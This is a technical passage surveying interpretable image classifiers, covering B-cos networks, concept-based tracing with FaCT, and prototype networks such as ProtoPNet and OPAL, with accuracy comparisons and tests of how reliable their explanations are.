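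The B-cos layer simplified an earlier and more expensive design. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, built CoDA networks, whose units compute a fresh set of weights for each input:

w(x) = g(Mx + b), output = w(x)·x.

Here M is a learned matrix, and g rescales the weights so that their norm is at most 1. The bias b affects the output only through the weights, so the contributions are still complete. M has a low rank, so it can store only a few patterns, and training fills it with the most frequent ones. When the team trained a rank-3 unit on 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits, the main directions of M showed the three digits without the noise.

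On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the smaller CoDA networks classified 92.6–93.8% of the test images correctly, about the same as a ResNet with 110 layers (93.6%). But they took so long to train that the team had results for only 100 of ImageNet's classes, where accuracy was 76.5%.

*Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) later changed the units to limit an upper bound on the norm instead of the norm itself, so that the computer never has to write out the full weight vector. In one test, this cut memory use from 30.0 to 9.7 gigabytes and training time by more than a third.

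For the full ImageNet, researchers replaced only the last parts of a trained ResNet-50 with CoDA layers. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.7% with two CoDA layers and to 71.4% with five. Each added layer extended the trace further back, but it still ended at feature maps computed by ordinary ResNet layers. The same replacement did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, so results from small datasets may not hold on larger ones.

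B-cos layers keep a fixed set of weights and only rescale them, so they can replace the linear and convolutional layers in existing designs. This made full ImageNet training practical.

### Accuracy when trained from scratch

When Böhle and colleagues trained a nine-layer B-cos network on CIFAR-10, raising B made the maps clearer but lowered accuracy, from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 93.2% at B = 2 and 92.4% at B = 2.5. Each unit in this network computes two B-cos outputs and passes on the larger one. With only one output per unit, accuracy at B = 2 was 91.5%. An ordinary ResNet-56 reached 93.0%.

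On ImageNet, the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the network's design and training. The table gives the share of images for which the right class got the highest score. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Network | Epochs (B-cos) | Ordinary | B-cos | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90 | 70.4% | 69.0% | 1.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 90 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 0.8 |
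| ResNet-50 | 90 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 0.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 90 | 78.3% | 76.6% | 1.7 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 100 | 77.6% | 75.6% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 600 | 80.9% | 79.5% | 1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 82.3% | 80.2% | 2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 600 | 84.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |

The often-quoted loss of 0.2 points for ResNet-50 is the smallest among the 11 CNNs in the standard test, and it was measured against a baseline with modest training. The longer training recipe, which also varies the images more, raised the ordinary ResNet-50 by 4.8 points and the B-cos version by only 3.6, so the gap grew to 1.4 points. ConvNeXt, the newest of these designs, lost the most accuracy. Böhle and colleagues point out that its developers had carefully tuned the training recipe for the ordinary version, and they expect similar effort to improve the B-cos version. That is plausible,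 but a user who wants the best available CNN still gives up more accuracy than one who is content with an older ResNet.

The team also compared the B-cos networks with ordinary networks that it trained without biases. Nine of the 11 B-cos networks were more accurate, and the other two were behind by at most 0.6 points. The B-cos ResNet-50 led by 2.4 points and the B-cos ResNet-101 by 6.2. They led because the ordinary networks lost accuracy without their biases. The ordinary ResNet-101, for example, fell from 77.4% to about 70.1%. The comparison suggests that the cosine factor itself does no harm and that much of the accuracy loss comes from giving up biases. Users who choose a B-cos network still lose that accuracy, because they could otherwise use an ordinary network with biases.

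In vision transformers, the drop in accuracy shrinks as the network grows. It was 10.3 points for the Tiny size, 5.2 for Small, 0.9 for Base and 0.7 for Large. The team trained these baselines with the same recipe, so the comparison is cleaner than for the CNNs, where it used published accuracies. Putting four convolutional layers in front of the transformer reduced the drop to 5.3 points for Tiny, 1.2 for Small, and nearly zero for Base and Large.

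### Converting trained networks

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, showed how to convert a trained network into a B-cos network, so that the effort already spent on training it isn't wasted. They first rewrite it as a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, which leaves its outputs unchanged. For example, the first layer must now accept six colour values instead of three, because each normal value is joined by its inverse. The layer gives half of each old weight to the normal value and minus half to the inverted one. After the usual normalisation of the image, the inverted value is exactly the negative of the normal one, so the two contributions add up to the old result.

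Arya and colleagues then set B to 2 and all biases to zero, which changes what the network computes and lowers its accuracy. They therefore train it further on its original task. They also tried raising B and shrinking the biases gradually, but making both changes in one step worked about as well. After further training, a ResNet-18 reached 71.5% accuracy without biases and 71.2% with them, so it did not need the biases.

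The converted networks keep their ReLUs but do not normalise their weights, so the strict bound on the output, which the original argument for alignment relied on, no longer holds. Where a batch normalisation layer follows, the size of the weights makes no difference, because that layer divides it out. The maps were as clear as those of networks trained from scratch, which suggests that their clarity comes mostly from the cosine factor.

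| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-Small | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% |
| ViT-Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ViT-Large | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

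Conversion beat training from scratch by 2.5 points on average across the study's 12 networks, four of which are transformers with convolutional layers in front. The smallest transformers account for most of this gap. ViT-Tiny lost 10.3 points when trained from scratch but only 1.0 when converted, so a small B-cos transformer can represent a good solution, but that solution is hard to reach by training from a random start.

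Five of the 12 converted networks were also more accurate than the ordinary networks they came from. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the converted networks had up to 90 more epochs of training. With the newer ResNet-50 weights, conversion lowered accuracy by 3.6 points from the ordinary network's 80.9%. The B-cos ResNet-50 that Böhle and colleagues trained for 600 epochs reached 79.5%, so for this network long training from scratch gave a better result than conversion, which takes less training.

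Conversion saves a lot of computing. Ten of the 12 converted networks reached the accuracy of the version trained from scratch for 90 epochs, on average 5.2 times faster. DenseNet-121 needed 18 epochs and ViT-Tiny 10. The other two, the largest transformers with convolutional layers, did not reach it. These figures leave out the computing used to train the ordinary network, which is reasonable when someone else has already published it.

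Arya and colleagues also converted a version of CLIP, a large network that matches images with text descriptions. They trained the converted network to produce the same image representations as the original, using far less data than the original needed. It did better than an existing method that links a frozen B-cos network to CLIP through one linear layer, but not as well as CLIP. Its traces show which pixels contributed to an image's similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a cow".

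### Language, graphs and image generation

The same layer works outside image classification, though its effect on accuracy varies by task. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT, a 2018 language model, and two related models in *B-cos LM*. They set B to 1.5 and combined the conversion with the training for each task. The converted BERT lost about 1 point of accuracy on sorting news articles by topic and on detecting hate speech, and 4.2 points on judging whether film reviews were positive.

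Here, the contributions belong to words or parts of words. Wang and colleagues masked the words with the largest contributions and measured how far the predicted probability fell. On the news articles, it fell by 64 percentage points on average, compared with 58 for the best post-hoc method on the same network.

The newest extension is to graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) prove that the trace stays complete if the network sums the information each item receives from its neighbours. They compared B-cos networks (with B = 2) with ordinary ones of the same depth and width, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

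| Task | Ordinary | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Finding patterns in artificial networks | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Activity of compounds against lung cancer cells | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Activity of compounds against HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The accuracy losses on the two chemical datasets, the tasks closest to practical use, are larger than those of most B-cos image classifiers. Raising B from 1 to 2 improved accuracy here, because a unit with B = 1 and no ReLU is linear and therefore too limited. Raising B further slightly lowered accuracy on the real datasets. A trace took about a millisecond to compute, compared with 61–78 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients. The trace assigns contributions to atoms and their properties but not to the bonds between them. Groß and colleagues caution that the method suits classification and that they have not worked out how to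 extend it to predicting quantities.

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the layer to networks that generate images.

A trace in a B-cos network can cover just part of the network. Multiplying the matrices up to a middle layer shows which pixels activated a particular feature there, and multiplying the later ones shows how much that feature added to the logit. In a B-cos DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found features that responded to bicycle wheels, the beaks of red birds and faces with headgear, across different colours, sizes and poses. *FaCT* (2025) builds on this by combining B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders to find such concepts automatically, and traces each logit through them.

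## Giving individual filters a stable meaning

A pixel trace shows where the evidence lies, but not which feature the network detected there. If the trace of a misclassified photograph highlights a ball, the network may have responded to its round shape, its colour or the hands around it. To find out, one can divide the logit among filters instead of pixels. This is easy for the filters in the last convolutional layer of a CNN that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, because the logit, apart from the bias, is already a weighted sum of their average activations. But a list of filter contributions helps a reader only if each filter responds to one recognisable pattern.

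### Why ordinary filters mix patterns

In ordinary CNNs, many filters respond to several patterns. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) gives the example of a high-layer filter that responds to both a cat's head and its leg. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) notes that each filter also responds to several classes, and each class activates several filters.

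Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. The loss depends only on the class scores, and the next layer combines all the feature maps, so it can recover a pattern from the joint activity of several filters. Mixing even has an advantage, because it lets a network represent more patterns than it has filters. Suppose two filters have the activations (3, 0) for a cat's head, (0, 3) for a wheel and (2, 2) for grass. Three units in the next layer can tell these apart:

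- ReLU(h₁ − h₂) is positive only for the head.
- ReLU(h₂ − h₁) is positive only for the wheel.
- ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3) is positive only for the grass.

This fails if a head and a wheel appear at the same position, since (3, 3) also activates the grass unit. If that rarely happens, the network loses little accuracy. But someone who studies the first filter alone will find that it responds to both heads and grass.

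### One object part per filter

Zhang and colleagues changed the training so that each filter in the highest layers responds to one part of one kind of object. Their method needs no labels for the parts. It adds a loss for each filter, which compares the filter's feature map with a set of templates. A map of n × n cells has n² positive templates, one for each position where the part could be. The template for a given position has the value

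τ · max(1 − βd/n, −1)

at a cell d steps away, counting horizontal and vertical steps. Here τ is a small positive constant and β is 4. On an 8 × 8 map, the template is τ at the chosen position, τ/2 one step away, zero two steps away and −τ from four steps onwards. One further template, for images of other classes, is −τ everywhere.

The loss is the negative of the mutual information between feature maps and templates. Mutual information here measures how much one can learn from a map about which template it matches. Minimising the loss makes each filter respond to only one class, and at only one place in each image. The method assigns each filter to the class whose images activate it most. The network also multiplies each feature map by the template centred on the map's highest value and sets negative results to zero, which removes activity far from the peak.

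Zhang and colleagues tested this on four older CNNs. They left out residual networks such as ResNet-50 because skip connections in these networks mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map. They measured how clear the filters were by how often a filter's most active area overlapped sufficiently with the annotated body part it matched best. In VGG-16 networks trained to recognise a single kind of animal, this happened in 77.0% of images for the average filter, up from 49.5% with ordinary training.

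The effect on accuracy depended on the task. Ordinary CNNs were more accurate in all 12 comparisons where the task was only to separate one kind of animal from other images, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. When the task was to distinguish several kinds of animal, the interpretable CNNs were more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 8.0 points. The table shows the results for six animals from the Pascal VOC Part dataset. The six-class results are for networks trained with the softmax loss.

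| Network | One animal, ordinary | One animal, interpretable | Six animals, ordinary | Six animals, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 96.8% | 94.2% | 81.9% | 88.0% |
| VGG-S | 97.7% | 95.5% | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| VGG-16 | 98.7% | 95.4% | 89.7% | 91.6% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make the rest of the learning easier when there are several classes. The comparison is confounded, however, because the interpretable networks had an additional convolutional layer. The tasks also had at most 30 classes, so the gains may not carry over to a larger task such as ImageNet.

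The method also rules out useful filters. If every filter belongs to one class, a network cannot have a single wheel filter for cars, buses and bicycles. Zhang and colleagues left shared parts to future work.

### Filters tied to classes

Liang and colleagues let classes share filters. They train a gate, a table with a row for each class and a column for each filter in the last convolutional layer. The entries lie between 0 and 1, and each column contains at least one 1, so every filter serves at least one class. In some epochs (one in three on CIFAR-10), the network multiplies each feature map by the entry for the image's true class. This blocks most of the filters that serve other classes, so the network has to classify the image with the rest. A penalty on the sum of the entries keeps the table sparse. In the other epochs, the network trains as usual. The gate requires the true label,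 which new images lack, so the finished network runs without it.

A ResNet-20 trained this way reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.7% for ordinary training, and a ResNet-152 reached 85.2% on six kinds of animals, compared with 84.5%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the method does not sacrifice accuracy, but their ResNet-18 lost 1.9 points on ImageNet, the hardest of the three tasks (67.8% against 69.8%). That network has 512 filters in its last layer for 1,000 classes, so not every class can have its own filter.

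To check that the network used the filters to recognise their assigned classes, the team removed those that the gate had linked to aeroplanes, and the network then failed to recognise aeroplanes. An ordinary network still recognised them after losing the 10% of its filters that aeroplanes activated most. Removing filters gives better evidence than a set of example images, because it shows what the network's output depends on.

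Knowing which class a filter is assigned to still doesn't reveal which pattern it detects. An "aeroplane filter" might respond to wings, the sky or a runway. If it contributes strongly to the aeroplane logit, the reader learns little beyond the logit itself.

### Five features per class

Another way to make the last layer readable is to use fewer features. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) builds on QPM (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model). QPM first trains a network with a loss that encourages its features to differ from one another. It then uses an optimisation to select 50 features and assign five to each class, favouring features that correlate with the class, differ from each other and respond to small areas. Finally, it trains the network further with this assignment fixed. The last layer's weights are all 0 or 1, so a class's score is the sum of its five features,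 each averaged over the image.

In a ResNet-50, this replaces 2,048 features per class with five. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.9% on photographs of 200 bird species and from 92.5% to 92.1% on photographs of car models. The share of the features' weighted activation that fell on the bird or just around it rose from 60.7% to 82.9%.

The short lists make classes easy to compare. In DINO-QPM, which applies the method to a frozen vision transformer called DINOv2, Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features. The remaining feature for Brewer's blackbird lies on the beak, which birdwatchers also use to distinguish the two species. DINO-QPM reached 88.3% accuracy on the birds, slightly more than the 87.9% reached by a linear classifier on DINOv2's summary of the whole image.

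But a feature that appears on the beak may also depend on the rest of the image, because attention layers have already passed information between patches. The method seems to need this exchange. Accuracy was only 86.5% with the largest of the three DINOv2 sizes that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, and they suspect that its patches contained too little information about the whole image.

### Concepts chosen in advance

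In a concept bottleneck model, the designer chooses concepts before training, such as "striped" or "has a beak". An encoder scores the image for each concept, and a simple classifier computes the class from these scores. A user can read and correct the scores, but the encoder remains an opaque network, so the class can be traced back only as far as the concepts. The concept names can also mislead. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) points out that many recent versions compute both the concepts and the classes with linear layers, and two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. Tapli and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the encoder, after which random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy was still about 60%,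 compared with 1% for guessing, so the scores contain a lot of information about the class that is unrelated to the names. With relevant concepts, the model reached 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same image features. Distillation, which trained the model to reproduce that classifier's outputs, raised this to 85.5%. The loss in accuracy also depends on the underlying networks. With the best combination they tried, it was only 0.4 points, calculated before rounding (96.1% against 96.6%).

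### Tracing through learned concepts

*FaCT* combines readable features with an exact trace from the logit to the features and from the features to the pixels. It inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers of a trained B-cos network.

A sparse autoencoder gives each pattern its own entry in a much longer list. At every position, it takes the vector F of feature values and computes u = ReLU(WF), which has 8,192 or 16,384 entries. It keeps only the largest few, usually 16 or 32, and sets the others to zero. A second matrix V then turns the list back into an approximation of F, and training makes this approximation, Vu, as close to F as possible. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent one recurring pattern, which the researchers call a concept. In the earlier example with two filters, the head, the wheel and the grass could each have an entry.

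Researchers often run such an autoencoder next to a network in order to study it, which leaves open how much the network uses the concepts. In FaCT, the later layers receive Vu instead of F, so they have no other information about the image. Like the B-cos layers, the autoencoder has no biases, which makes two sums exact:

logit = Σ_k Σ_i w_k(i) u_k(i),

Σ_i u_k(i) = Σ_p v_k(p) x(p).

Here u_k(i) is the activation of concept k at position i, and x(p) is the value of input p. The weights w_k(i) come from the input-dependent linear map of the layers after the concepts, and the weights v_k(p) come from that of the layers before them. The first sum divides the logit among concepts, and the second divides a concept's total activation among pixels. With autoencoders in two layers, one can also trace later concepts to earlier ones. In one photograph of a school bus, an early concept for yellow contributed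 4.3% of the logit, and an early concept for curves contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels.

The team tested this with a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer, and kept the B-cos layers unchanged while training the autoencoders. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3 points compared with the plain B-cos networks. This loss comes from what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it shrinks if more concepts can be active. Plain B-cos networks are usually already less accurate than black-box ones, so the total loss is larger. The autoencoders add little computing time, with the DenseNet taking 108–112 seconds to process 50,000 images instead of 104.

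The concepts can help explain an error. A DenseNet classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, with logits of 3.7 for volleyball and 3.0 for basketball. The pixel traces for the two classes didn't show why. The concept traces showed that the same concepts contributed to both logits, including ones for balls, jerseys and limbs. In the slides for *FaCT*, one shared concept supplies 3.1% of the positive evidence for one sport and 4.9% for the other. Class-specific filters would hide this overlap, because each class would have its own version of "ball".

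### Do the concepts have a stable meaning?

The team used DINOv2 features to measure whether a concept responds to the same thing in different images. For each image, they averaged the features over the pixels that activated the concept, giving more weight to pixels with larger contributions. They then calculated how similar these averages were between images and subtracted the similarity expected from random pixel maps. Identical features would score close to 1. The average was 0.09 for the channels of a plain B-cos ResNet-50 and 0.37 for FaCT's concepts. FaCT's concepts are therefore much more consistent by this measure, though still far from perfectly so, and the scores depend on which things have similar DINOv2 features.

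Human ratings broadly agreed with the DINOv2 score. In a user study, 38 volunteers rated concepts from 1 to 5 for interpretability, based on the ten images that most activated each one. The sample contained 200 FaCT concepts and 60 channels from a plain B-cos network, half of each from early layers and half from late ones. The volunteers rated the FaCT concepts much higher. For late-layer concepts, every volunteer's ratings correlated positively with the DINOv2 score, and for 20 of the 38 the correlation was above 0.7.

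Some volunteers saw a concept's images with the pixel traces and others saw them without. For early-layer concepts, the traces raised ratings by about half a point on average. In an extreme case shown in the slides, the rating for a concept for upward-facing curves rose from 1.8 to 4.3. But the comparison focuses on concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the traces. Because different people rated the two versions, some of these concepts would probably have scored higher with the other group by chance, so the true benefit may be smaller. The volunteers also only rated the concepts. Asking them to predict when a concept would be active would have better tested whether they understood it.

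The deletion test checks the concepts' contributions rather than their appearance. The team removed concepts in order of contribution and recorded how quickly the leading logit and the accuracy fell, using 400 images from 50 classes. Both fell faster than when the team ordered the concepts by either of two post-hoc measures of importance, saliency and Sobol indices. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sobol indices, which estimate importance from random perturbations. Because there were so many concepts, the team used only 4 sampling designs, compared with 32 in earlier work, and even that took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

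Halfway through the networks, removing just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These few are active in every image and contribute to every decision. The test shows that the network needs them, but not how much of a typical decision they explain, because the team does not report what percentage of the logits comes from them. They probably store the average feature vector, which an ordinary autoencoder could keep in its biases. Removing the biases therefore seems to have moved part of their function into the concepts, much as one B-cos network used the edges of its images as a bias. Contributions from such concepts count towards a complete trace but reveal little about what distinguishes a particular image. When the team kept these concepts and deleted only others, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, and FaCT's contributions still identified the important concepts better than the post-hoc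 measures did.

The concepts' names are less certain than their contributions. People name a concept by looking at the images that activate it or by using software that suggests words. For the concept that the team called "limbs", the best of the software's three leading suggestions was "flexible", and for a man in a sports shirt it was "rugby". The same B-cos network can also yield different sets of concepts, each with traces that add up exactly. When the team trained autoencoders on the same layer with different limits on the number of active concepts, the resulting lists had a similarity of 0.70–0.76, where 1 would mean identical.

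## Classifying by similarity to learned examples

People usually work out what a filter or concept means from images that activate it. A prototype network makes such examples part of the calculation by comparing parts of each new image with its prototypes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), the best-known network of this kind. Its explanations take the form "this part of the image looks like that part of a training image".

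### How ProtoPNet computes a score

An ordinary CNN without its final classifier, called the encoder, turns a 224 × 224 photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a vector z of 128, 256 or 512 features. A prototype p is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues trained the network to recognise 200 bird species and gave each species ten prototypes. At every cell, the network computes the squared distance between z and p and turns it into a similarity:

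similarity = log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)].

The constant ε keeps the result finite when z equals p. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so the score measures how strongly the pattern appears anywhere in the image, but not where or how often it appears.

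A linear layer without a bias multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up. At the start of training, each class gives a weight of 1 to its own prototypes and −0.5 to all others. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype of that species and 4.392 to a wing prototype. Suppose the network had only one other prototype, from a different species, with a similarity of 2. The woodpecker's logit would then be

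1 × 6.499 + 1 × 4.392 − 0.5 × 2 = 9.891.

The trace from the logit to the prototypes is therefore complete.

Training has three stages. The first trains the encoder and the prototypes while the last layer's weights stay fixed. One penalty pulls at least one cell of each training image towards a prototype of the right class, and another pushes the cells away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of its class, so a reader can see the prototype as a piece of a real photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves confident correct predictions unchanged if the prototypes move only a little. The last stage adjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so the network relies less on what a bird does not look like.

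To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest box that contains the highest 5% of its values.

### Accuracy on bird photographs

Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary version of each network on the same photographs, cropped around the bird. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Encoder | Ordinary | ProtoPNet | Accuracy cost (points) |
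|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | −1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | −2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | 3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 2.1 |

ProtoPNet improved on the two weakest baselines and fell short of the other four. The best ProtoPNet was 2.1 points less accurate than the best ordinary network. Summing the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a reader then has to consider 30 prototypes per species instead of ten, and ordinary networks usually gain from such combinations too. Cropping the photographs also raised accuracy; on whole photographs, three single ProtoPNets reached only 72.7–75.7%.

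Later designs changed the prototypes. Deformable ProtoPNet (2022) splits each prototype into smaller pieces that can shift to fit the bird's pose. PIP-Net (2023) drops distances and projection. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes each of PIP-Net's last feature maps as a prototype. A softmax at every position makes the prototypes compete, and the network takes each prototype's highest value. The last layer has no negative weights, so a prototype can only add evidence. Before learning the classes, PIP-Net learns to activate the same prototypes in two altered copies of an image.

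Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, compare PIP-Net with an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. PIP-Net was slightly more accurate on birds (84.3% against 84.2%), cars and pets, but 4.5 points less accurate on dog breeds and 3.8 points less accurate on flowers.

### Fixed prototypes in OPAL

Most prototype networks learn the encoder and the prototypes at the same time, and they need extra penalties to keep several prototypes from becoming the same. OPAL (Orthonormal Prototype Alignment Learning), by Carretero and colleagues, instead fixes the prototypes before training, then trains the encoder to match them in a single stage with the usual classification loss.

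Orthonormal vectors have a norm of 1 and lie at right angles to one another. OPAL uses the simplest ones, which have a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Each class gets five, so 200 bird species need vectors with 1,000 entries. The network computes a prediction as follows:

1. A layer of 1 × 1 filters turns the encoder's output into one map per prototype.
2. A softmax across the maps at each position makes the prototypes compete for it.
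3. The highest value in each map becomes one entry of a vector s, and dividing s by its norm gives z.
4. Each class has a fixed anchor a_c, with equal entries in the places of its own prototypes, zeros elsewhere and a norm of 1. The class's logit is −‖z − a_c‖.

Suppose there are two classes with two prototypes each, and the highest values are s = (0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Then z is about (0.67, 0.67, 0.22, 0.22), and the anchors are (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). The distances from z to the anchors are 0.32 and 1.17, so the logits are −0.32 and −1.17, and the network predicts the first class.

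The ranking of the classes is simple to trace, even though a distance is not a sum of contributions. Since z and a_c both have a norm of 1, ‖z − a_c‖² = 2 − 2 z·a_c, and z·a_c is proportional to the sum of the class's own entries in s. OPAL therefore predicts the class whose five highest values have the largest sum, and each value comes from one position in the grid.

OPAL's prototypes, however, are more like class-specific filters than stored examples. They are not pieces of training images, so Carretero and colleagues show what each one means by displaying the regions that activate it most in other images of the same class.

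The tests of OPAL covered three sizes each of ResNet, EfficientNet-V2 and ConvNeXt on five datasets. OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of the 45 combinations of network and dataset, and was 2.94 points more accurate on average. Its largest loss in accuracy was 1.0 point. The bird and car datasets account for about four-fifths of the total gain.

| Dataset | Average gain over nine networks (points) | Range |
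|---|---|---|
| Birds | 4.5 | 1.4 to 8.2 |
| Cars | 7.6 | 2.4 to 12.4 |
| Pets | 1.1 | −0.2 to 2.5 |
| Dogs | 1.1 | −0.5 to 2.4 |
| Flowers | 0.4 | −1.0 to 1.7 |

Both versions started from the same ImageNet weights and trained for 30 epochs with the same images, image alterations, learning rate and batch size, and the team repeated each run with three random seeds. But this shared recipe seems to have suited the ordinary networks badly. The ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 72.6% on birds, whereas Chen and colleagues got 82.3% from a smaller ResNet-34 on photographs cropped in the same way. The ordinary ConvNeXt's accuracy on cars fell from 87.8% to 83.9% and then 82.1% as the network got larger. On ImageNet, the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 76.7% and OPAL 76.1%, but the published ConvNeXt-Tiny reaches 82.5%. The results are good evidence that OPAL loses little or no accuracy under this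 recipe, but they don't show that it beats a well-trained ordinary CNN.

OPAL's lead over older prototype networks is also uncertain, because some of the older networks' results come from earlier papers. The 79.2% given for ProtoPNet on birds is the same as Chen and colleagues' ResNet-34 result, so OPAL and ProtoPNet probably used different encoders.

Carretero and colleagues also removed parts of OPAL to see what each contributes. The fixed anchors raised accuracy by 4.07 points on average. The competition between prototypes mattered more for the explanations. The team scored how often a class's five prototypes peaked at the same position, from 0 (all different) to 100 (all the same). The average score was between 0 and 5 with the competition and between 72 and 94 without it. On pets and dogs, accuracy was slightly higher without the competition, so redundant explanations can't be detected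 from accuracy alone.

### Where the trace stops

In ProtoPNet and OPAL, a class can be traced to particular cells of the encoder's output but no further, because the encoder is an ordinary CNN with large receptive fields. The pixels under a highlighted cell may therefore not be what raised the score. Carretero and colleagues call the highlighted patch the exact evidence for a prototype's contribution, which is true of the cell but not necessarily of the pixels.

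*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two but not the third, which requires that patches with similar features also look similar to people.

### Noise and compression

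Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption in both directions. They first added noise to images, too faint for people to see, that was designed to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the image. In one example, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the image. It gave this match a higher similarity than it had given the real head, and still named the right species.

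The team could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of 200 photographs for a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-18 encoder, and in 93.0% for one with a ResNet-34. Adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images, lowered these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the ResNet-34.

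Such noise rarely occurs by accident, but the second experiment used a more common kind of damage, JPEG compression. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen when images come from different sources. The networks reached 80–82% accuracy on test photographs with the same pattern of compression and only 45–50% on the original test photographs. The whole drop comes from those 100 species, so accuracy on them must have fallen by roughly 60–70 points. The networks had learned to use compression as a sign of the species, while their explanations highlighted parts of the bird.

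The team fixed this by randomly compressing training images of all species, so that compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy on the original photographs was then 76.3–77.7%, between 0.6 points higher and 1.9 points lower than that of ProtoPNets trained without any compression. Similarities became more stable, though not fully. This fix only works if the designer already suspects the misleading signal, which ProtoPNet's explanations did not reveal.

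### Changes outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether the box contains the evidence. They kept the pixels inside the strongest prototype's box unchanged and altered those outside it to lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would stay the same.

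In a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 encoder, the score fell by 23.7% on average and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The accuracy of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, fell from 82.5% to 70.4%. In TesNet, which measures similarity differently, the score fell by only 3.4%, but accuracy fell by 5.8 points. These are worst-case changes, so they show that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but they don't show how much those pixels usually affect it.

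Sacha and colleagues also trained networks to avoid the problem. During training, they blanked out everything outside the highlighted area and penalised any change in the similarity map. They also covered random rectangles in the training photographs. With both measures, changes outside the box lowered the ProtoPNet score by only 1.7%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs was 76.5%, about the same as before. The penalty lengthened training by about 40%. Its highest setting cut ProtoTree's accuracy to 72.4%, while a weaker one left it at 82.9%. ProtoPNet trained this way still lost 2.5 points of accuracy when pixels outside the box changed, so its boxes are more reliable but not exact.

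### Car prototypes and hidden triggers

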